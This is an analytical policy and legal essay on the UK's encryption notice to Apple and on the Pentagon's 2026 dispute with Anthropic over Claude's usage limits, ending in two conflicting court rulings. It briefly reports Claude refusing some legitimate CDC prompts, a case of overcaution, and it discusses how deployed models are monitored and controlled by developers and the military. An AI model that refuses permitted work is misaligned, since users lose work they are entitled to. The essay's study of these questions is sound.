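The tribunal set out these assumed facts in an order of 27 August, described in Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. The notice required Apple to provide and maintain a way to disclose categories of data from a cloud backup service, and to remove electronic protection where practicable. It applied to iCloud users worldwide and to their data whether or not ADP protected it. Officials could use the capability only with warrants aimed at particular people, organizations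 or premises, or at several of them in a single investigation. Bernard Keenan, a specialist in surveillance law at University College London, thought the details were far more specific than the government would have liked.

Computer Weekly took the order as a sign that Britain had not yet dropped its worldwide demand, although Gabbard had announced the agreement eight days earlier. That may be right, but the assumed facts may have described only the notice Apple was challenging, not the governments' later agreement.

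### A second notice and a second claim

On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September that covered only British users. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption* pointed out that it was unclear how Apple would apply that limit to, for example, an American living in London or a British citizen in New York. ADP remained unavailable to new users in Britain.

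On 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances". Apple and the Home Office had agreed that the case should not go ahead, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Keenan suggested that the government had kept its access to British users' data, while Apple may have thought it would lose against a narrower notice. If Apple did accept the narrower notice, it had stopped doing so by July 2026, when it brought a new claim. Legal restrictions kept it from publicly explaining why, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*.

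Privacy International and Liberty had continued with their own case and amended it in February 2026. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* lists the full hearing for December 2026, but in September the parties agreed that that date was no longer practical.

### The ruling of November 2026

At a hearing on 17 September 2026, the Home Office still would not confirm that Apple had received any notice. Its lawyer said that confirming it would help hostile actors. In February, the Information Commissioner had ruled that the Home Office could refuse to confirm or deny holding information about the notice (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)).

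On 19 November the tribunal, in a judgment by Carmichael and colleagues, rejected the Home Office's argument. It confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice, and found that the government had not shown that confirming this would damage national security. It also inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorized the briefings behind the newspaper reports. The Home Office said it had investigated the leaks and found no government source, but gave no details. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the department also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 ruling had done any harm.

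The government had also let Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staffs but forbidden it to discuss the matter with Congress, according to a letter from two American legislators. The judges treated the permission as another departure from the policy of neither confirming nor denying that the order existed. They noted that anyone could find out from Google's chatbot (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

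The ruling makes secrecy harder to defend once officials have briefed the press, but it would do less for a company whose notice had never leaked. The judges accepted that publishing all the details of Apple's notice would damage national security, and will decide later which ones the public can see. The evidence for the main points therefore still varies:

| Point | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Britain gave Apple a technical capability notice | The tribunal confirmed it in November 2026 |
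| Apple stopped offering ADP to new British users | Apple's own announcement |
| The first notice covered iCloud users worldwide | Leaks, and the tribunal's assumed facts |
| Britain dropped the first notice | Gabbard's announcement and press reports |
| The second notice covers only British users | Press reports from unnamed sources |
| The notice is lawful | Undecided |

Apple has five grounds for its challenge, and the tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public: whether the power covers interception outside Britain, and whether the home secretary can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. A win on the second would also protect other companies, because the government could not use these notices to dictate product design. Apple also argues that the government did not consult it properly and that the notice interferes disproportionately with rights under the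 European Convention on Human Rights. The government could still avoid a ruling by withdrawing the notice or settling the case.

### The case for the power and the replies

After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that a judge can authorize police to enter a criminal's home or open a parcel, and that the online world should be no different. The spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has had for years. Officials never have direct access to a company's systems, and they need a warrant approved by a judicial commissioner to get data from Apple. The spokesperson added that elected governments and independent judges, not "the boardrooms of technology companies", should make decisions about public safety.

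Leaving ADP alone has a real drawback, because Apple cannot look for images of child abuse in files on its servers that it cannot read. Any check would have to happen on the customer's own device. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it the next year after heavy criticism.

The word "maintain" is fair for the default service, where Apple already holds the keys, but misleading for accounts that were already using ADP, because Apple had no access to maintain. Computer Weekly expects Apple to lose any argument about data it can already decrypt, and to focus on customers' right to hold their own keys. The nearest precedent, a European human rights case about the messaging service Telegram, suggests that systematically weakening encryption is a disproportionate interference with privacy.

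FIPR says that nobody can build a back door that only well-meaning people can use. It would rather see police hack the devices of particular suspects, and cites the hacking of EncroChat, a brand of encrypted phone popular with criminals, as an example. But in 2018 two senior technical specialists at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, warned that hacking depends on keeping software flaws secret, while governments are under pressure to disclose the flaws they find so that companies can fix them.

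Under the assumed facts, officials would need targeted warrants, so those facts do not support FIPR's further claim that a notice gives the state "bulk access". But Apple would have to weaken the protection of every account to be able to comply with such warrants.

The limit to British users did not reassure the civil liberties groups. Privacy International's legal director said the second notice might be as big a threat to security worldwide as the first, and EFF warned that other governments could issue similar orders. EFF's warning is a good argument against building a means of access into ADP, because Apple could then no longer tell any government that it was unable to help. The warning applies less well to what has happened so far, because Apple removed the feature in Britain and says it has not built any such access.

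### What limited the order

The tests in the Investigatory Powers Act did not prevent the first notice. If the reports and the assumed facts are accurate, the home secretary and a judicial commissioner both accepted a demand that covered every iCloud user worldwide. They may have narrowed an earlier draft, but nobody outside the process can tell. The Act does not rule out any design change in advance, so Apple had no prohibition to cite. CALEA gives American officials no comparable power over iCloud.

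Withdrawing ADP protected Apple's product design and left customers abroad unaffected, but British customers lost the feature. This was workable because the government objected to the feature and was content for Apple to remove it. An agency that wants to use a product, such as an AI model, gets nothing when the company withdraws it, so the agency has more reason to keep pressing the company.

American objections best explain why the second notice was narrower. British officials gave that reason to the press, and the reported change followed within weeks of Gabbard's announcement. Apple's lawsuit may have contributed, since the power's reach abroad was an obvious point to challenge in court, but the government backed down before any judge had ruled on that question.

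This protection extended only as far as American interests. In October 2025, two senior British government figures told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to rescind the order. The protection also depended on the leak, because the notice barred Apple from telling the American government, and Gabbard learned of the notice from the newspapers.

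## 2025 to March 2026: Anthropic's contract limits and the Pentagon's demand

Unlike the British officials in Apple's case, the Pentagon wanted to keep using the product in dispute. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. No statute required either limit. By 3 March 2026 the Pentagon had formally declared the company a supply chain risk.

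### What held the limits in place

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has only some of this protection:

- *Training.* Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and a trained model may refuse a request.
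- *Monitoring.* On the commercial version, software looks for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov it only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software can't affect what the model does.
- *A usage policy.* Customers agree not to use Claude for certain purposes. By January 2026 the military policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

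The court called the military policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Anthropic can supply a replacement, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it.

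If an agency had used Claude to track Americans in bulk, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a leak, if at all. The telegraph customers of 1945 had the same problem, since they could not enforce a rule without knowing that someone was breaking it.

Training can limit how a model is used without anyone monitoring it, but it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

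### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", according to contract records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government (Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's restrictions and, while they were in force, had given the company a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

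That September, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon first insisted on an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let it and its contractors use Claude for anything the law did not forbid. The two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for more than three million military and civilian staff and contractors. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording.

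On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every AI supplier. In a memorandum on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also told his staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably behave as intended. After this, Michael could not exempt Anthropic without departing from his superior's order.

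Relations worsened in February over reports that Anthropic had asked how American forces used Claude in capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use*, Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, said she did not see why the question upset anyone, because the technology "fails in unpredictable ways". Michael later complained in court papers that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. By then Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

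Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

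### The reasons on each side

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, mainly because it thought current models were too unreliable to control them. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that relying on current models would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve the reliability of these systems, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

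Amodei's case against surveillance rested mostly on a gap in the law. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for huge numbers of people. Amodei argued that this was legal only because the law had not caught up. If he was right, an "all lawful uses" clause would permit it.

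Michael mainly argued that elected officials, not a company, should decide. He also said that rules against autonomy could lead to deaths. He told reporters that the military would have 90 seconds to bring down a hypersonic missile launched by China, and that a human might react too slowly to stop a swarm of drones. He added that the Pentagon had regulated autonomous weapons for years.

Michael also worried about depending on one supplier. In February 2026, Claude was still the only leading AI model authorized for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to DefenseScoop. Michael recalled asking himself what would happen if "some refusal happened" in the middle of a fight and left troops at risk, Fortune (2026) reported. He said Anthropic had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to phone the company for permission to go beyond one of its limits. Anthropic denies having asked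 for any role in approving operations. The court found no evidence that the company wanted any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

If exceptions to the limits required a phone call, Michael was right that the arrangement would not work in combat. But the sudden refusal he feared would depend more on Claude's training than on the contract. An "all lawful uses" clause would not have prevented it, because the same model would still have refused the same prompts after Anthropic signed.

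His argument about democracy is strongest on surveillance, where Anthropic wanted to forbid something it admitted might be legal. It is weaker on weapons, because there the company was also warning a customer about a defect in its own product, which it was well placed to know about.

### The Defense Production Act threat

The Defense Production Act is a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the relevant part of it grants two kinds of power:

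- The government can move its orders ahead of other customers' orders. Officials do this regularly, including for software.
- The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Officials used this power to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but it is largely untested in court.

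Whether the Act could override Anthropic's limits depends on what officials ordered. If they demanded the same model without the usage policy, the government could argue that this was an existing product on different terms, covered by its power to set conditions. Anthropic could reply that it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, so the government was demanding a new product. Regulations under the Act let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought neither side had an easy case, but the Act's broad wording arguably favored the government.

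Such an order would have been easy to carry out. The Pentagon already had Claude on its systems and Anthropic could not switch it off, so only the contract would have had to change.

Officials might instead have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to refuse less. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly say that the government can make a company create one. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares this demand with the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software. The government would have started from a stronger position than it had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act expressly lets it compel production, whereas the FBI had only the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in other laws. Anthropic could also have made Apple's compelled-speech argument, which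 no court has settled for the training of AI models.

An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said officials had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. But the threat could work without a court ruling, because defying an order under the Act is a crime. Rozenshtein therefore expected Anthropic to obey under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order.

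Amodei pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. A supply chain designation is meant to remove products that an adversary might sabotage, while an order under the Defense Production Act would have kept Claude in military systems because national defense needed it. The Pentagon could explain both threats by arguing that it was dangerous to rely on a supplier with its own rules. That is a reason to find a second supplier, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude.

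### The refusal and the designation

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the clause a "simple, commonsense request".

Qwest's lawyers could cite a privacy statute and estimate the fines for breaking it. Amodei had no such law to cite, because Congress had not set rules for military AI. He could only defend Anthropic's judgment about its product and about what surveillance a democracy should allow.

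President Trump acted before the deadline, posting an order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban that would have reached far beyond military contracts.

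Lawfare took this to mean that the administration had dropped the Defense Production Act threat. But some compulsion remained. Hegseth announced that Anthropic "will continue" to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, invoking two procurement statutes. Anthropic received it the next day. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on 9 March, and two courts later reached opposite results.

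### What OpenAI agreed to

On 27 February, the day of the announcements, OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply models for classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) said the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI claimed that its contract had more guardrails than Anthropic's. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk.

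OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allowed "all lawful purposes", and its original surveillance clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning existing law. After heavy criticism, they added new wording on 2 March. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

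The amended agreement differs from the limits Anthropic wanted to keep:

| Subject | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use for lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not "independently direct" weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
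| Intelligence agencies | Some already use Claude | The NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies need a further agreement |
| Technical control | None once the model is running | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software, and its staff take part |

On weapons, the wording adds very little to "all lawful uses", because it applies only where existing rules already require human control. The Pentagon writes some of those rules and could relax them. OpenAI says this would make no difference, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published clauses support this best for a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which they cite with its date, 25 January 2023. Elsewhere they refer to "applicable law", which would normally mean whatever law is in force when the Pentagon uses the model. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous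 Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) raised this question within days. Even if a contract can freeze the law, it would only preserve rules that Amodei already considered too weak on surveillance.

The amendment of 2 March adds a ban on deliberately tracking Americans with commercially purchased data, a practice Amodei had described as legal. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, and critics cited by TechSpot objected that the Pentagon could still collect Americans' data in bulk as a by-product of other activity. The NSA already collects some of Americans' messages this way under section 702. The exclusion of the NSA may also be easy to undo. OpenAI wrote that serving such agencies would take "a new agreement", but Altman described it as "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

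OpenAI's technical controls could matter more than the wording of its contract. The company says it can check for itself whether the Pentagon crosses its red lines, and that cloud-only use keeps its models out of weapons that must run them on board. Anthropic had no comparable way to check. Outsiders cannot test OpenAI's claims because the work is classified. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

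The Pentagon agreed to let OpenAI run the safety software on a military system, which gives a company more practical power to block a use than Anthropic had. The Pentagon's objection to a vendor's veto therefore cannot fully explain why it rejected Anthropic's terms. One plausible reason is that OpenAI's contract presented its limits as existing law, while Anthropic openly asked for more than the law required.

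### Google and the other developers

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose". According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed not to use the models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control". Google cannot veto a use. It also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept full discretion over its safety settings.

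By May, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and only Anthropic had refused, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's limits did not bind these other companies, as a statute would have, so Hegseth could tell Amodei that other vendors were available.

The Pentagon also wanted to change how the models behave. One version of OpenAI's contract, obtained by The Intercept, asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft, and the Pentagon also denies that it was in the final contract. But Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and that a separate document shows OpenAI agreeing on 6 February to a contract version with the same number as the one containing the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the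 version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if OpenAI rejected the clause, the Pentagon had asked for it. A developer that signed such a clause would be promising to train its model to refuse less, so it could no longer rely on that training to enforce limits that the contract left out.

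## March to December 2026: two courts, two statutes, opposite results

Anthropic had to challenge the Pentagon's supply chain designation in two courts because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued it under two statutes. On 27 August 2026, a federal trial judge in California struck down one version as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. These are rare rulings on what a government may do to a company that turns it down. No court ever decided Joseph Nacchio's claim that the NSA had punished Qwest for refusing to help it.

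### Why there were two cases

The older statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. It lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons. A company that objects can sue in an ordinary federal trial court.

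Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier of information technology and stop contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. The company has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit to review the decision (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*), and no other court may hear the challenge.

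Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Either designation alone could keep Claude out of the military's most sensitive systems, so the company needed to win both cases.

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But they define a supply chain risk differently:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
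|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | The same first two acts, or "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | A national security system | A covered information technology product |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |
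| Notice to the company | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, with a chance to respond, unless the need is urgent |

The 2018 definition is broader in almost every respect. It does not require an adversary, and its term "manipulate", unlike "subvert" in the other definition, does not always imply hostility. But both lists begin with sabotage and malicious acts, so a lawyer can argue that "manipulate" covers only similarly hostile conduct.

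The cases diverged within a month. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, along with President Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The order came from the same three judges who later decided the case, including the one who dissented (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)).

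The government appealed Lin's order but did not ask for an emergency stay. It hardly needed one, because the other designation still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### What the California judge found

In her August judgment for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin called the record behind the designation "slim". The government's entire reasoning was in a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael wrote while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The memorandum was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation.

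Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behavior during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it has no access to installed models. On 17 March Michael still told the court that such interference was "reasonably likely". A week later his next declaration dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in future versions of the model. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its statement that it could not trust Anthropic.

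Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

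The government argued that negotiating a contract is not speech. Lin replied that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern, and that limits on military AI are one. As evidence of motive, she cited Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's complaint that it had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had accepted the same usage limits for two years without recording any supply chain concern, and raised one only after the dispute became public.

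Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. But they also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing the Pentagon's terms would not have prevented the designation, so the refusal alone could not explain it. When she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" an answer.

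Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice. The designation harmed Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for government work, and the Constitution normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government does both. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling issued nine days earlier in a case about a company called Hesai. That ruling required notice before the Pentagon labeled a firm a "Chinese military company", unless officials could show a particular need for urgency. Officials showed no such need in Anthropic's case. With notice, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude.

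Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. The statute concerns covert acts and hacks, but Anthropic had stated its terms in public. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". In Lin's view, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

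Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his six identical letters did not discuss any. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the department's top intelligence official, but Michael wrote it instead. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because Hegseth or Congress might have acted differently with better information.

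Lin found the decision arbitrary for much the same reasons, and she thought the stated justification was a pretext. The Pentagon produced that justification one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Two days after Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memorandum, he told the company that a deal was close. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in several sensitive areas. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model.

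The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but he never withdrew it. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract. In court, the Justice Department described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers said the designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work, or even from using it under a general license to write software for a national security system.

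Anthropic lost its claim, against every defendant, that Trump had no power to order all agencies to stop using its products. It had supported the claim with only passing references to procurement statutes, and Lin ruled that this did not show the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The loss made little difference, because she found the order retaliatory and decided to block it. She also cancelled the section 3252 designation.

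The judgment does not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Lin wrote that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The judgment therefore protects Anthropic from a penalty, but it does not protect the company's limits on weapons and surveillance.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned only the section 4713 exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a risk the statute covers. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks, and those restrictions had stopped government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The majority said this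 had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

None of these facts involves secret sabotage. In its later petition for a rehearing, Anthropic described the majority's rule as applying "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). This is the losing side's description, but it fits the reasons Katsas gave.

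The wording of section 4713 makes such a reading possible. In ordinary English, a company can "manipulate" a product just by controlling how it works, and a model that refuses a request "denies" the user a function. The definition also covers a product's design and production, and a developer designs a model's behavior largely through training. On this reading, it matters much less that Anthropic has no access to installed models, because the restrictions are already in Claude when the Pentagon receives it, and each new version comes with its own training.

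Katsas's opinion describes that training. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written constitution, whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. Anthropic presents this training as a safety feature, but the majority treated the resulting restrictions as a reason to exclude Claude.

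The two incidents look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals the government stressed in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, on the commercial version of Claude. Amodei had also assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The majority was more willing to defer to officials on such matters. It concluded that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

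The majority also rejected the due process claim, finding that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received notice on 4 March but the written determination only on 19 March. The government's decision on reconsideration arrived in early June. This process came after the penalty had begun, whereas Lin had required it beforehand. Section 4713 lets an agency head delay notice for urgent national security reasons, but Anthropic argues in its petition that Hegseth skipped a step Congress required.

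### The same timeline, read two ways

On the First Amendment, the appeals court agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it disagreed about what caused the exclusion. In the passage that Reason reproduces, Katsas noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post contained "pungent statements", but read it as mainly about that refusal.

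Neither the timing nor Michael's memorandum settles this argument. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a final refusal of the contract term and a public criticism of the Pentagon, and the government announced its measures the next day. Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when the company went to the press.

With mixed motives like these, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without Anthropic's speech, which it failed to do. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

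The two courts were also judging different measures. A contract dispute does not explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude, or why military contractors could not sell Anthropic unrelated goods. It more plausibly explains removing Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which was all the D.C. Circuit had to consider. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore more convincing for the broad measures than for the designation itself.

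### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that the 2018 Act did not authorize the exclusion. That was enough to decide the case in Anthropic's favor, so she did not reach the First Amendment question. At oral argument in May, she had spoken of a "spectacular overreach" and seen no "evidence of maliciousness", while Katsas and Rao worried more about an unpredictable "black box" (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

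The text gives good support for her conclusion. Courts often read a general word at the end of a list as covering the same kind of thing as the specific words before it. Here the specific words are about sabotage, malicious functions and extracting data, which suggests that "otherwise manipulate" means some comparable attack. If it meant controlling how a product works, every supplier would manipulate its own product by designing it, and the other words in the list would be largely redundant.

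The requirement to consider less intrusive measures supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could just not buy it. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, so this was a realistic option.

The majority's side can point to the history of the two laws. Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert" in 2010 but "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, and courts usually assume that different words mean different things. But "any person" may widen the group of people who can pose a risk, for instance to include an American employee who plants malicious code, without widening the kind of conduct that counts.

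### When an open limit becomes the risk

Under Lin's reading, a company that wants to restrict how an agency uses its product can defend itself by stating its terms publicly, because a supplier that does so is not a saboteur. Openness helps little under the majority's reading, because a supplier that enforces its limit makes it less certain that the product will do what the agency wants, and that uncertainty can be the supply chain risk.

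If a developer sells the Pentagon a model on the condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance, but never asks how the model is being used, the condition depends entirely on trust. If the developer does ask, officials can cite the question as a reason to doubt it, as Michael did when an Anthropic executive asked about a military operation. Trying to enforce a contractual limit can therefore get the developer formally excluded, and it may also lose its place in other contractors' military work.

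The majority's reasoning is harder to follow on the difference between a contract term and a trained refusal. It held that Hegseth excluded Anthropic for rejecting "all lawful uses", but the risk it described came partly from restrictions inside the model, which signing the clause would not have removed. OpenAI has a classified contract even though it also keeps control over its safety software. The majority could reply that a supplier willing to sign is more likely to fix a refusal when the Pentagon complains. That is a sensible reason to prefer one supplier, but as a legal test it would let the Pentagon decide which developers' safety measures count as a risk.

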